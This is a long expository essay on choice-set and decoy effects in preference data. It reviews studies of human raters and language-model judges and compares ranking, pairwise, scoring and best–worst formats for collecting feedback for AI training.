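Showing raters one text at a time doesn't remove context, because they remember what they have just read. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three people score 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). In an interview afterwards, one of them said she suspected that reading several subjective texts in a row had made her look for signs of objectivity in the next one and score it as more objective than she would have after objective texts.

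This is one person's recollection, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. But it can be tested because the texts came in random order. If earlier texts affect ratings, each score should correlate with the one before it. With 1,000 scores from one rater, a correlation of about 0.09 would be detectable.

Four months later, two of the raters scored 250 of the texts again, and their old and new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42. These correlations probably understate the raters' consistency, because Gailit and colleagues had chosen 220 of the 250 texts for having one rater's score more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Choosing texts this way picks out scores that were unusual by chance, and a rater's second score will tend to be closer to the other raters' scores.

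A sequence effect differs from a choice-set effect in that the text that causes it belongs to an earlier task. It matters here because it also affects pairwise collection, where a rater who has just read three terrible pairs may be kinder to the fourth. A test of choice sets should therefore randomize the order of prompts for each rater. Otherwise, a block of tasks with decoys could change the verdicts on later tasks without decoys.

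### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

In Wu's experiment, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of language-model responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After some choices, participants saw the chosen response alone on a new page and were asked to justify their choice. On four of the 20 trials, they saw the rejected response instead, under a line stating that they had selected it as the better one.

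Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of the 200 swapped trials. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness. One participant had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 9% may understate how many people noticed. A trial counted as detected only if the written justification mentioned the swap, so someone who saw it but didn't want to complain would be counted as not noticing. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness, including nine who described the swap in a later questionnaire but hadn't objected to any swap. Because 39 of the 50 participants detected none, Wu's confidence interval for undetected swaps (86% to 94%), which seems to treat the 200 trials as independent,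 is probably too narrow.

Participants compared only pairs, and the swap came after they had chosen, so the experiment can't show whether a third response changes a choice. It does suggest that asking raters whether C influenced them would be a poor test, because many will give a fluent reason for a choice they never made. Their reasons for a ranking are similarly weak evidence that the ranking wasn't influenced.

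Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Many pairs in real preference data are therefore almost evenly matched, and a decoy should have the most effect on such pairs. Wu cites a 2025 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues as evidence that simple changes in wording or display can shift raters' preferences.

### Public data that could be reanalysed

PRISM, the dataset of scored conversations that Kirk and colleagues collected, shows the same 21 models alongside different rivals in different conversations, but it is too small to reliably detect a ten-point shift in people's preference between two models when a particular third model is present. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,960 of its conversations, in which people scored two to four responses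 to their opening prompt. The 21 models form 210 pairs, so even if every conversation had four responses, each pair would appear together about 227 times. A particular third model would be present in about 24 of those, far fewer than the 385 judgments per group needed to detect a shift of that size.

Pooling sets across models would help. We could then test whether a response does better against its rival when the set also contains a response that is similar to it but worse. But the sets containing such a response would no longer be chosen at random. Similar responses are more common on prompts with a standard answer, and people may judge responses to those prompts differently regardless.

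Length would also make a reanalysis harder to interpret. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's ratings of AI responses rose by 5.56 points for each standard deviation of extra length, with the prompt, model and position held constant. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusals or disclaimers subtracted 2.14. A worse copy of a long response is usually long too, so a preference for length could look like a decoy effect. The later turns of PRISM conversations are even less useful, because the participant's first scores determined which model wrote them.

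Kyrychenko and colleagues found that more toxic responses got lower scores on average but had higher odds of being the top-scoring response, mainly in conversations about controversial topics. A response can win with a modest score if the others in its set score lower, so an analysis of winners alone would mix a response's own quality with the quality of the others.

In Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues, at least ten raters judged each of 2,582 sets of four responses, so its estimates for each set are much better than PRISM's. In the team's survey, about 5,000 people saw each of the 60 prompts. But everyone who saw a prompt saw the same four responses, so the survey doesn't show how they would have judged just two of them.

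New raters could supply the missing groups by choosing among two or three of the four responses, with the existing choices serving as the full-set group. Detecting a five-point difference around an even split would take about 930 new choices per subset, compared with 1,560 in each group if both were new. The new raters would have to come from the same five countries and read the same translations.

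The original raters named only a favourite, so the odds of A over B could change because raters disagree, even if nobody's preference changed. Regularity, the condition that adding responses never raises an existing response's share of the votes, gives a stricter test because disagreement alone can't violate it. If a response gained votes when the others appeared, that would be good evidence of a choice-set effect. Finding no gain would be much weaker evidence against one, because the added responses also take votes away and could hide a moderate gain.

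## What happens when language models do the ranking

Language models now often replace human raters. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judge compares responses, and developers train on its judgments as they would on a person's. If the judge's order of two responses depends on which other responses are in the list, its labels violate IIA, whether or not human labels do.

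Language-model judges are also much easier to test than people. Fatigue and memory of the previous task don't affect their rankings, so researchers can give a judge the same two responses with and without a third, in every possible order. For *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made almost 300,000 calls to one model for $6.79.

The order in which responses appear strongly affects the verdicts of language-model judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of responses in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs. A judge choosing at random would reverse 50%, so many of these verdicts must have depended on position.

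### Swapping the third response

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested whether swapping a third response changes how language models rank two others. It used prompts with four responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Two Llama 3 models from 2024, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, ranked {A, B, C} and then {A, B, D}, with A and B listed in the same positions both times. When C or D was listed last, the smaller model reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases and the larger one in 7.1%. When C or D was listed first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%.

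The researchers report no repeats of an unchanged list, so these figures can't be compared with the rate of reversals from random variation alone. A judge that samples its answers and puts A above B 95% of the time, whatever else is in the list, would reverse its verdict between two runs 9.5% of the time. A judge that always gives its most likely answer would never reverse on a repeat, but a small change to the prompt could still reverse a close verdict.

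The gap between the two positions is harder to attribute to noise. A Llama model's representation of each word depends only on the words before it. The model therefore represents A and B identically in both lists when the changed response comes last, but can represent them differently when it comes first. The figures don't show which way the order moved, and C and D were ordinary responses, so we can't tell whether a decoy effect was involved.

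The judges were also inconsistent when they compared responses in pairs. In 10.8% of cases for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger one, the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C.

The paper's main experiment tested how style affects judges' verdicts. The researchers recorded verdicts on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared two answers, and in about 9% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The four judges, from the Llama and Qwen families, gave similar results.

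This suggests that a judge gives more weight to superficial differences when it sees two answers together, but it isn't a choice-set effect, because the response itself changed. The experiment also had no control in which the model rewrote the answer without changing its style. Scores on a scale from 1 to 7 can also tie, which leaves fewer verdicts to flip. On pairs of equally good answers in another dataset, the scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while the judge declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although it was allowed to.

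Ties don't fully explain the effect, which also appeared when one answer followed all the formatting instructions and the other broke one to three of them. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the judges' accuracy when they compared the two, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but had little effect when they scored the answers separately.

### Removing an option

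In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked five models from the first half of 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to rank the four possible answers to 1,140 exam questions. They then removed one answer and asked for a ranking of the other three. A similarity score of 1 means the three answers kept their order. Removing a wrong answer gave average scores between 0.65 and 0.81, and removing the correct one gave 0.50 to 0.66.

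These scores are difficult to interpret. Under the published formula, two random orders of three options would score at least 0.67 on average, which is more than any of the models scored after losing the correct answer. The score therefore probably reflects something besides changes in order. Zhao and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so random sampling did not cause the low scores. Relabelling the options with numerals instead of letters gave similarities of about 0.87 to 0.93, which suggests that removing an option changes a ranking more than relabelling does. The researchers acknowledge that exam questions, unlike preferences, have a right answer. Once that answer is removed, the order of the remaining wrong ones means little.

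*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar problem with survey questions. Asked how important family is, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing the option "not at all important", which had received almost no probability, might change those figures to 75% and 15%. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

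### Decoys described by numbers

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, ran the classic decoy experiment on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One candidate for a nursing job had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and another had six and three. The decoy had two and five, worse than the first candidate on both counts but better than the second on patient care.

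Averaged over all the orders, the decoy raised the target candidate's share of choices in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4. In the sixth, mechanical engineer, GPT-4 showed the effect once the decoy had the same degree as the target. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect. A warning that explained the attraction effect with an example made no significant difference, although a test on six jobs could easily miss a moderate improvement.

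An earlier study, *Instructed to Bias*, compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. It used prices and quality ratings for frying pans, phones, cars and houses. The table gives the change in the target's share, in percentage points, when the researchers added a decoy. A positive number indicates an attraction effect.

| Model | Target is the expensive option | Target is the cheap option |
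| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 DaVinci, untuned | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002, tuned | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003, tuned | −2 | +8 |
| T5, untuned | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B, untuned | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, tuned | +24 | −3 |
| GPT-4 (2023), with one example in the prompt | +38 | +5 |

The paper concludes that tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases. The evidence for decoys is mixed, since five of the eight scores for the tuned models other than GPT-4 are negative.

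Some of the negative scores reflect biases the models had even without a decoy. Untuned DaVinci nearly always chose the last option. The researchers showed the options in every order, so a model that always chose the last one would pick the target in half of the two-option prompts and a third of the three-option prompts, a change of −17 points. Flan-T5 chose the expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so adding one could lower that share but hardly raise it.

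Both studies described nearly everything in numbers or ordered grades, and Frederick and colleagues found that the attraction effect in people is most reliable with numbers. Neither study shows how a judge would respond to a decoy among written answers.

### A test with a measured noise floor

Rajput and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They registered their hypotheses and decision rules before the main run. Jev classified texts, for example by identifying the topic of a bank customer's message. For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label and measured the change in the log-odds between the first two.

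Jev gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so the researchers ran every option set twice and subtracted the random variation. The shifts in the table come from the quarter or so of texts where both labels had at least a 5% probability. For comparison, the same measurement varied by 0.15 to 0.17 from run to run.

| Added label | Typical shift in log-odds | Top choice changed (all bank messages) |
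| --- | --- | --- |
| None, identical call repeated | – | 1% |
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | 6% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | 5% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | 5% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | 15% |

Even a label that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the odds between the other two. A shift of 0.3 in the log-odds would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%, depending on its direction. The shifts grew with the number of options, from 0.26 with four to 0.35–0.39 with eight and 0.8–1.0 with 255.

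Adding a label similar to the wrong answer, but worse, took probability from the wrong answer and moved the odds toward the correct one by 0.10, whereas the attraction effect predicts that such a label should help the wrong answer. A paraphrase of the wrong answer also took probability mainly from that answer, much as "feline" does from "cat". The correct label's average probability barely changed, from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas independence of irrelevant alternatives predicts a fall to about 0.49. The odds of the correct label over the original wrong one rose from about 1.9:1 to 2.7:1.

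Rajput and colleagues also tested two small models that always give the same answer to the same prompt. One scored each option separately, and its odds hardly moved (0.01 to 0.03). The other read the whole list, and one added option shifted its odds by 0.70 to 1.10. Repeating a prompt would show no noise in the second model, even though its odds depend heavily on the list.

Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed nearly all the dependence, but its accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. These results all involve short labels with a correct answer, so we can't infer from them how often a judge would reorder two long responses.

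### Real answers and newer judges

The closest test to preference collection is in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). Eight models answered 200 prompts from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Four language-model judges then chose the best answer from sets of two or three. The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, from 2026, and GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.2, all from 2025.

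A typical set contained an answer from Llama 3.1 70B and one from an unrelated model. The third answer came either from Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to the first model, or from another unrelated model of similar strength. The judge saw three answers in both conditions, which kept the reading load about equal, and the researchers rotated the answers' positions.

When the set included a near-copy of the Llama 3.1 answer, the log-odds of the unrelated answer over the Llama 3.1 answer rose by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which would turn an even split into about 52.5 to 47.5. All four judges shifted in this direction, so the near-copy took votes mostly from the Llama 3.1 answer.

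Much of this shift probably comes from pooling the prompts, because related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts. Pooled shares can therefore shift even if the judge's odds on every prompt satisfy IIA, much as pooling raters who disagree can violate IIA when no rater's preferences change. A reward model scores responses to a particular prompt, so the relevant comparison is within prompts, where the shift was only 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. By judge, it was 0.12 for GPT-4.1 nano and for DeepSeek V3.2, and not positive for the other two.

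The judges named only a favourite, so near-duplicates splitting the votes could explain even a shift within prompts. Such a shift doesn't show that a judge asked for a full ranking would change the order of the other two responses.

### Judges that rank during training

Some training methods make a judge's list matter more directly. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the language model samples a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

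$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. A response with a positive $A_i$ becomes more likely, and one with a negative $A_i$ becomes less likely.

When a reward model scores each response separately, which is typical according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the other responses in the group affect a response's $A_i$ but can't change the order of any two responses. When a judge reads the whole group before ranking it, the other responses can change that order. *GRRM* (2026) develops group-relative rewards for machine translation because GRPO depends on getting the order within the group right. According to the paper, a reversed pair pushes training in the wrong direction.

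Suppose a judge ranks four responses and we give them rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so their values of $A_i$ are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the presence of the last response makes the judge swap the middle two, training discourages the response it should have encouraged and encourages the one it should have discouraged. With human rankings, developers first fit a reward model to many lists, which averages out some of the errors, but here each of the judge's rankings is used directly to update the language model.

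Reversals in random directions should still largely cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias would not. For example, most of a group may be versions of one common answer. If the judge is prone to the attraction effect, the weak versions will make the best one look better, and training will push the model further toward the answer it already gives most often. If the judge only picks a winner and the near-duplicates split its votes, a rarer answer will gain instead. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction in a training run.

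The risk may also grow during training. As the model settles on one way of answering, the responses in each group become more alike and the judge's verdicts become closer. In Jev's case, adding a label changed the top choice for 14% to 16% of the contested texts, compared with 5% to 6% of all texts. But reversing two nearly equal responses does less harm.

### From judges to human raters

These experiments are direct evidence about training data labeled by a model judge. They are much weaker evidence about people, because models and people differ in ways that change the size of the effects. Jev changed its top choice in 1% of repeated calls, while people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed about a third of their judgments. Swapping the order of two responses reversed more than half of the verdicts in Awuni and colleagues' experiment, but human raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* only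 slightly favored the second response. Model judges also don't lose patience, so experiments on them can't show how people rank a list that is too long to read properly.

A model that responds like a person may be imitating its training data. That data probably includes published accounts of the decoy effect, and the nursing prompt closely follows the classic design. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Qwen would choose a safe option more often when it paid out in a currency that people subjectively prefer. When following this preference didn't lower the expected payoff, 37.5% of the simulated participants did so, compared with 17.0% when it halved the payoff. A decoy effect in a model could likewise come from text about human choices, so it wouldn't be independent evidence of the effect in human raters. Finding no effect in a model doesn't rule it out in people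 either.

Language-model judges are more useful for preparing a human experiment. Researchers could use them to screen candidate decoys cheaply before testing the best ones on people. Researchers could also run Bakshi and colleagues' design unchanged on human raters. If the shift were as small as the pooled shift in the judges, detecting it would take about 6,300 raters per group, each making one judgment.

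Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in existing human data, using PRISM ratings from 1,396 people who saw two to four answers at once. Ratings of answers from related models were more strongly correlated (0.27 to 0.50) than ratings of answers from unrelated models (0.14). But the shift in choices was clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, where it was large, at 0.40 in log-odds (interval 0.08 to 0.69). Because there were several comparisons, this one clear result could easily be due to chance.

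## Asking for a list or asking for pairs

If a third response can change how a rater orders the other two, developers could avoid the problem by showing only two at a time. But pairwise collection makes raters read more for each comparison, and they still judge each response in the context of another.

### One prompt, several ways to ask

In the egg example, the rater ranked the four responses A, B, D, C. Comparing every pair would take six tasks, but the collector can use fewer by choosing each task based on the earlier answers. The rater first compares A with B and C with D, then compares the two winners, A and D. A wins, so it is the best of the four. The rater then compares B with D. B wins, and D has already beaten C, so the order is complete after four comparisons. If D had beaten B, the rater would have needed a fifth comparison, between B and C. This procedure never needs more than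 five. Four can't always be enough, because four two-way answers can distinguish only 16 of the 24 possible orders.

The number of possible answers also limits how much information a task can provide. A pair has two outcomes, so a verdict provides at most 1 bit. A ranking of four has 24 outcomes, so it provides at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits. These are upper limits, and random rankings contain as many bits of data as careful ones. The last column of the table is a better guide because it uses the earlier measure of how many separate comparisons a task is worth when the responses are equally good.

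| What the rater does | Responses read | Possible answers | Maximum bits | Pairs known | Equivalent separate pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compares one pair | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Compares all six pairs | 12 | 64 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Sorts by comparing pairs | 8 to 10 | 24 | 4.6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Ranks all four | 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Picks the best and the worst | 4 | 12 | 3.6 | 5 | 3.6 |
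| Picks the best | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The second column counts a response each time it appears in a task. Per response read, a full ranking gives as much information as 0.96 separate comparisons and a pair gives 0.5, so ranking is nearly twice as efficient. Counting the pairs that a ranking puts in order would have made it look three times as efficient. Picking only a favourite gives 0.38, less than a pair. Recent datasets that ask for one favourite out of four or five may therefore collect less information than pairs would for the same amount of reading, unless one response is clearly better than the rest.

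### Reading takes most of the time

These comparisons per response matter only if raters spend most of their time reading, and the available evidence suggests that they do. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four raters compared long answers to difficult questions about a document. With outliers excluded, they took an average of 419 seconds to choose the better of two answers. When they also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked boxes to explain why, they took 455 seconds, 9% longer. The researchers suggest that recording the reasons adds little time because a rater already has to read both answers carefully to choose between them.

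This is consistent with an earlier finding, cited in *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), that picking the best and worst items from a set takes about 4.5 times as long as putting one item in a category. Sets usually have four items, so reading alone would account for a factor of four.

None of these studies timed raters as they ranked three or more language-model responses, so any comparison of lists with pairs is an estimate. If time grows in proportion to the number of responses read, a ranking of four would take about 14 minutes at the pace of CH-Wang and colleagues' raters, and all six pairs would take about 42. At $18 an hour, the ranking would cost $4.20 and the pairs $12.60. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because raters comparing pairs will skim a response the second and third times they see it, and raters ranking four long responses will have to reread some of them.

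The saving also depends on response length. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) spent $720 on 2,000 comparisons of summaries and chatbot replies, each judged by two raters. That is 18 cents per judgment, or 36 seconds of work at $18 an hour. A comparison of the long answers would cost about $2.10 at the same wage, nearly 12 times as much. Lists therefore save developers the most money when responses are long, but raters are also most likely to skim long responses.

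It is harder to say which format produces more reliable verdicts, because the published agreement rates for language-model responses mostly come from pairs. In the 2025 study with the $720 budget, two raters agreed on 69% to 70% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. CH-Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.47 among their four raters. That corresponds to about 74% raw agreement if raters choose each side equally often. Neither study reports a comparable figure for lists.

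Machine translation researchers faced the same choice in 2007. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) recount in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that the WMT campaign switched that year from five-point scales to ranking five translations at once, because raters agreed more with each other and with their own earlier judgments. Also in 2007, Vilar and colleagues argued for comparing two translations at a time, which they considered more intuitive. The WMT change is evidence that ranking works better than scales, but it doesn't show whether ranking five translations at once works better than comparing two.

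### Cycles that a list can't show

A rater who ranks A, B and C has to put them in a consistent order. A rater who judges the three pairs separately can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle. Two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are cycles, so a rater who answers at random will produce one a quarter of the time. With four responses and six pairs, random answers contain at least one cycle 62.5% of the time, because only 24 of the 64 combinations match a ranking. The same rater's rankings would never contain a cycle, even though they were also random.

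Cycles are therefore a useful check on pairwise data, but most of them may only be noise. Suppose a rater has a true order for three responses and gives the correct verdict on each pair with probability $p$, independently. A cycle occurs with probability

$$p^2(1-p)+p(1-p)^2=p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.8, which matches the rough noise floor of one change in three, noise alone will make 16% of triples cyclic, and a developer who found that rate would have no reason to look for another cause. A much higher rate would suggest that the rater uses different standards for different pairs, for instance by judging A against B on accuracy and B against C on length. The best and worst of three responses are easier to tell apart than responses next to each other in rank, so noise alone should produce somewhat fewer cycles than the formula predicts.

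Cycles can be very rare when the labels are nearly free of noise. In *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a language model compared videos of robots and answers to questions about them, and fewer than 1% of the groups contained a cycle. But no group had more than three items, and a group of two can't contain a cycle. Llama 3 judges produced cycles in 8% to 11% of cases in the experiment described earlier.

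Finding cycles in human data requires having the same rater judge all three pairs. If three raters judge one pair each, their verdicts can form a cycle even though each rater is consistent. Suppose the first rater's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A and the third's is C, A, B. If the first judges A against B, the second B against C and the third C against A, their verdicts form a cycle. A dataset with only one pair per prompt can't show cycles, so it is no better than a list for this purpose.

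Forcing a consistent order can help. A rater who sees three responses together may notice that her first impressions conflict and think again, and a developer would want the revised order. But a ranking looks the same whether she thought hard about the middle places or filled them in arbitrarily. Allowing ties, as WMT did, would let her say that she can't decide which of two responses is better.

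### A pair is a choice set of two

Pairwise collection fixes the number of responses on the screen, but the context still varies from one pair to the next. The egg response A looks thorough next to B, which is only "six minutes", but brief next to D, which has four paragraphs of chemistry. If these contrasts change what a rater pays attention to, the six verdicts reflect six different contexts, but a Bradley–Terry model fits them all with one score per response.

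Earlier pairs also become part of the context for later ones if one rater judges all the pairs in a row. In the sorting procedure above, she has read all four responses after two comparisons, so she makes her later choices with the whole list in mind. Developers can prevent this by giving the pairs to different raters or by spacing them over several days. The first option adds disagreement between raters to the data, and the second relies on raters forgetting what they read.

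Song and colleagues' experiment with professional translators gives some idea of how much a neighbouring text matters. The translators judged news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or only said which of two side-by-side translations was better. The same three raters judged a given translation in all three formats. The table gives the share of ties and the agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance.

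| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, better one chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Raters agreed more when they saw two translations together, but the gain was clear only for English–German, and only when they also marked errors. When they only chose the better translation, they agreed barely more than when they judged translations one at a time. Song and colleagues suspect that it is harder to weigh accuracy and style together without marking errors, and they found that side-by-side agreement was highest on the shortest passages. Choosing also cost about a third less, by their own estimate. One weakness of their comparison is that they collected the one-at-a-time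 judgments in 2023 for another purpose and the rest in 2024.

When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, raters marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 67.5% of the time if they saw them together. Here the second translation helped raters correct their judgments, much as a third response with an ulcer warning might. Consistency also rose from 27% to 47% for translations that never appeared side by side, so raters may have carried habits from one task to others.

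In the English–German data, raters marked errors in the same GPT-4 translations once beside another system's translations and once beside a human reference. The partner made little difference to GPT-4's average score, which was −0.29 beside the other system and −0.31 beside the reference, on a scale where the systems ranged from −0.35 to 0.87. Both partners were about as good as GPT-4, though, so this comparison doesn't show what effect a much worse partner would have.

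### Scores and direct comparisons disagree

Raters who score each response on its own don't see the neighbouring response. But Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that scores and direct comparisons often lead to different preferences. They sampled five responses per prompt from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Some raters scored individual responses from 1 to 7, while others compared pairs and could answer "equal". The researchers then turned the scores into preferences, so that a response with a 5 beat one with a 4. These preferences differed from the direct comparisons in 59.4% of the 500 pairs they checked.

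This figure is easy to misread, because most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format.

| Result | Share of the 500 pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both formats prefer the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats give "equal" | 13.3% |
| One format gives "equal", the other a preference | 45.0% |
| The formats prefer opposite responses | 14.2% |

Scores produced more ties than direct comparisons (41% against 31%), partly because raters gave many responses the top score of 7. When both formats showed a clear preference, they contradicted each other 34% of the time, which is close to how often the same rater changes her mind about the same pair.

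Different people supplied the scores and the comparisons, so some of the disagreement would have occurred even with a single format. The paper reports 62.7% agreement between raters who all compared pairs, counting a match as 1 and a case where only one side says "equal" as 0.5. Applying the same rule to the table gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so by this measure scores and comparisons disagree no more than two sets of direct comparisons do. The two percentages aren't exactly comparable, because the 62.7% compares one rater with the majority of three others, but the 59.4% can't be taken as the effect of the format alone.

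The format may still have some effect. When the researchers asked raters to explain a few of the contradictions, they found a pair in which raters who compared the responses preferred the denser one, while raters who scored them penalised it for its density. Model labels allow a cleaner test in one respect, because the same judge can work in both formats. In Wang and colleagues' robot data, the model's scores contradicted its own direct comparison of two items in 20% of cases. We can't infer from this how often a person would do the same.

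The choice of format also affected which trained system looked better. In the 2023 study, one reward model was trained on comparisons from GPT-3.5 and another on its scores, and each picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When human raters compared the results with a reference model's answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When the raters scored the answers instead, the model trained on comparisons gained about 4 points and the one trained on scores about 5. A developer who evaluates with the same format used for training may therefore overestimate how much better that format is.

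Scores do work well when the items differ a lot. In Han and colleagues' experiment, people placed Amazon product reviews on a slider from negative to positive, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the reviewers' own ratings of one to five stars. About 80% of the Alpaca responses scored above the middle of the scale, which leaves much less room to tell them apart.

### Formats between a pair and a full ranking

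In best–worst choice, the rater sees several items, usually four, and names only the best and the worst. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) explains that with four items this settles five of the six pairs. The paper also gives a simple score for each item, the share of times it was best minus the share of times it was worst. In the egg example, the rater would name A as best and C as worst, leaving B against D undecided. The half-trained reward model had that pair in the wrong order. The pairs that best–worst choice omits will often be close ones in the middle.

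Even so, a best–worst choice gives almost as much information as a full ranking, worth 3.6 separate comparisons against 3.8, and it spares the rater the most difficult decision. It introduces a small bias if developers split the answers into pairs. Suppose raters follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly, with the earlier weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The pairs known from best–worst choices then favour A over C by 4.5 to 1, when the true odds are 4 to 1, because the data omit this pair whenever both responses land in the middle. Under Khetan and Oh's rule, only the best response's three wins are safe to use. Discarding the other pairs removes the bias, but also most of the benefit of asking for the worst.

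Best–worst choice would take more work for language-model responses than research on short texts suggests. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) reports that, for judging how positive or negative terms are, three best–worst answers per term were as reliable as ten ratings per term. But each best–worst answer requires reading four terms, so three answers per term involve 12 readings, against 10 for the ratings. The difference hardly matters for single words or phrases, but if the same counts held for 250-word responses, raters would have to read 20% more text to reach the same reliability.

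The way raters enter their answers can also matter. Han and colleagues compared a standard best–worst form, with separate columns of buttons for the best and worst, with an interface where raters dragged four reviews along a vertical scale. The button form gave results closer to the reviews' star ratings, and the drag interface misplaced more reviews. Asking for a complete order with distances can therefore yield worse data than asking only for the best and worst, although only one worker did each task.

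Top-choice collection is simpler still, but it is the format most exposed to near-duplicates, as the three-response example showed.

A fourth option is to collect rankings and confirm some of them with pairs. After a rater has ranked A, B, C and D, the collector later shows her two of the four on their own and asks again. If one ranking in ten gets such a check, raters read only 5% more. A rater asked straight away will probably repeat her earlier order, either from memory or to be consistent. Using a different rater avoids this but adds disagreement between people. The collector should pick the pairs at random, because adjacent responses are the hardest to separate and will often reverse for that reason alone. Some of the checks also need to repeat the whole list instead of a pair. If pairs reverse the original order in 35% of checks and repeated lists do so in 33%, the list probably has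 little effect on the order. If the figures are 45% and 33%, something about the list probably does affect it.

### Predictions for lists and pairs

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the long ibuprofen response, B, to the short one, A, when they see only the two. Other raters rank A, B and a third response, C. The table shows the expected results in four cases. In the near-duplicate case, the 60% who prefer B like C just as much, and the other 40% prefer A to both. The decoy adds 9.2 points, as it did in Huber and colleagues' experiment. In the last case, 40% of the raters who see the list order A and B at random. C never comes first in the last two cases.

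| Case | Pairs: B above A | Lists: B above A | Lists: first choices, B to A | What else to expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIA holds | 60% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | The same figures whatever C is |
| C is a near-duplicate of B | 60% | 60% | 0.75 to 1 | B's odds fall further with each rewording added |
| C is a decoy that favours B | 60% | 69% | 2.2 to 1 | A gains instead if C is a flawed copy of A |
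| Raters only tire | 60% | 56% | 1.3 to 1 | Shares also drift toward 50% late in a long session of pairs |

The second column is the same in every row, so a developer who collects only pairs can't tell these cases apart. That may not matter if the developer only wants to know how people compare A with B. A developer who collects only lists would see nothing unusual about 69% without the 60% to compare it with. First choices alone are especially ambiguous, because B's odds could fall either when C is a near-duplicate of B or when C is a decoy that favours A.

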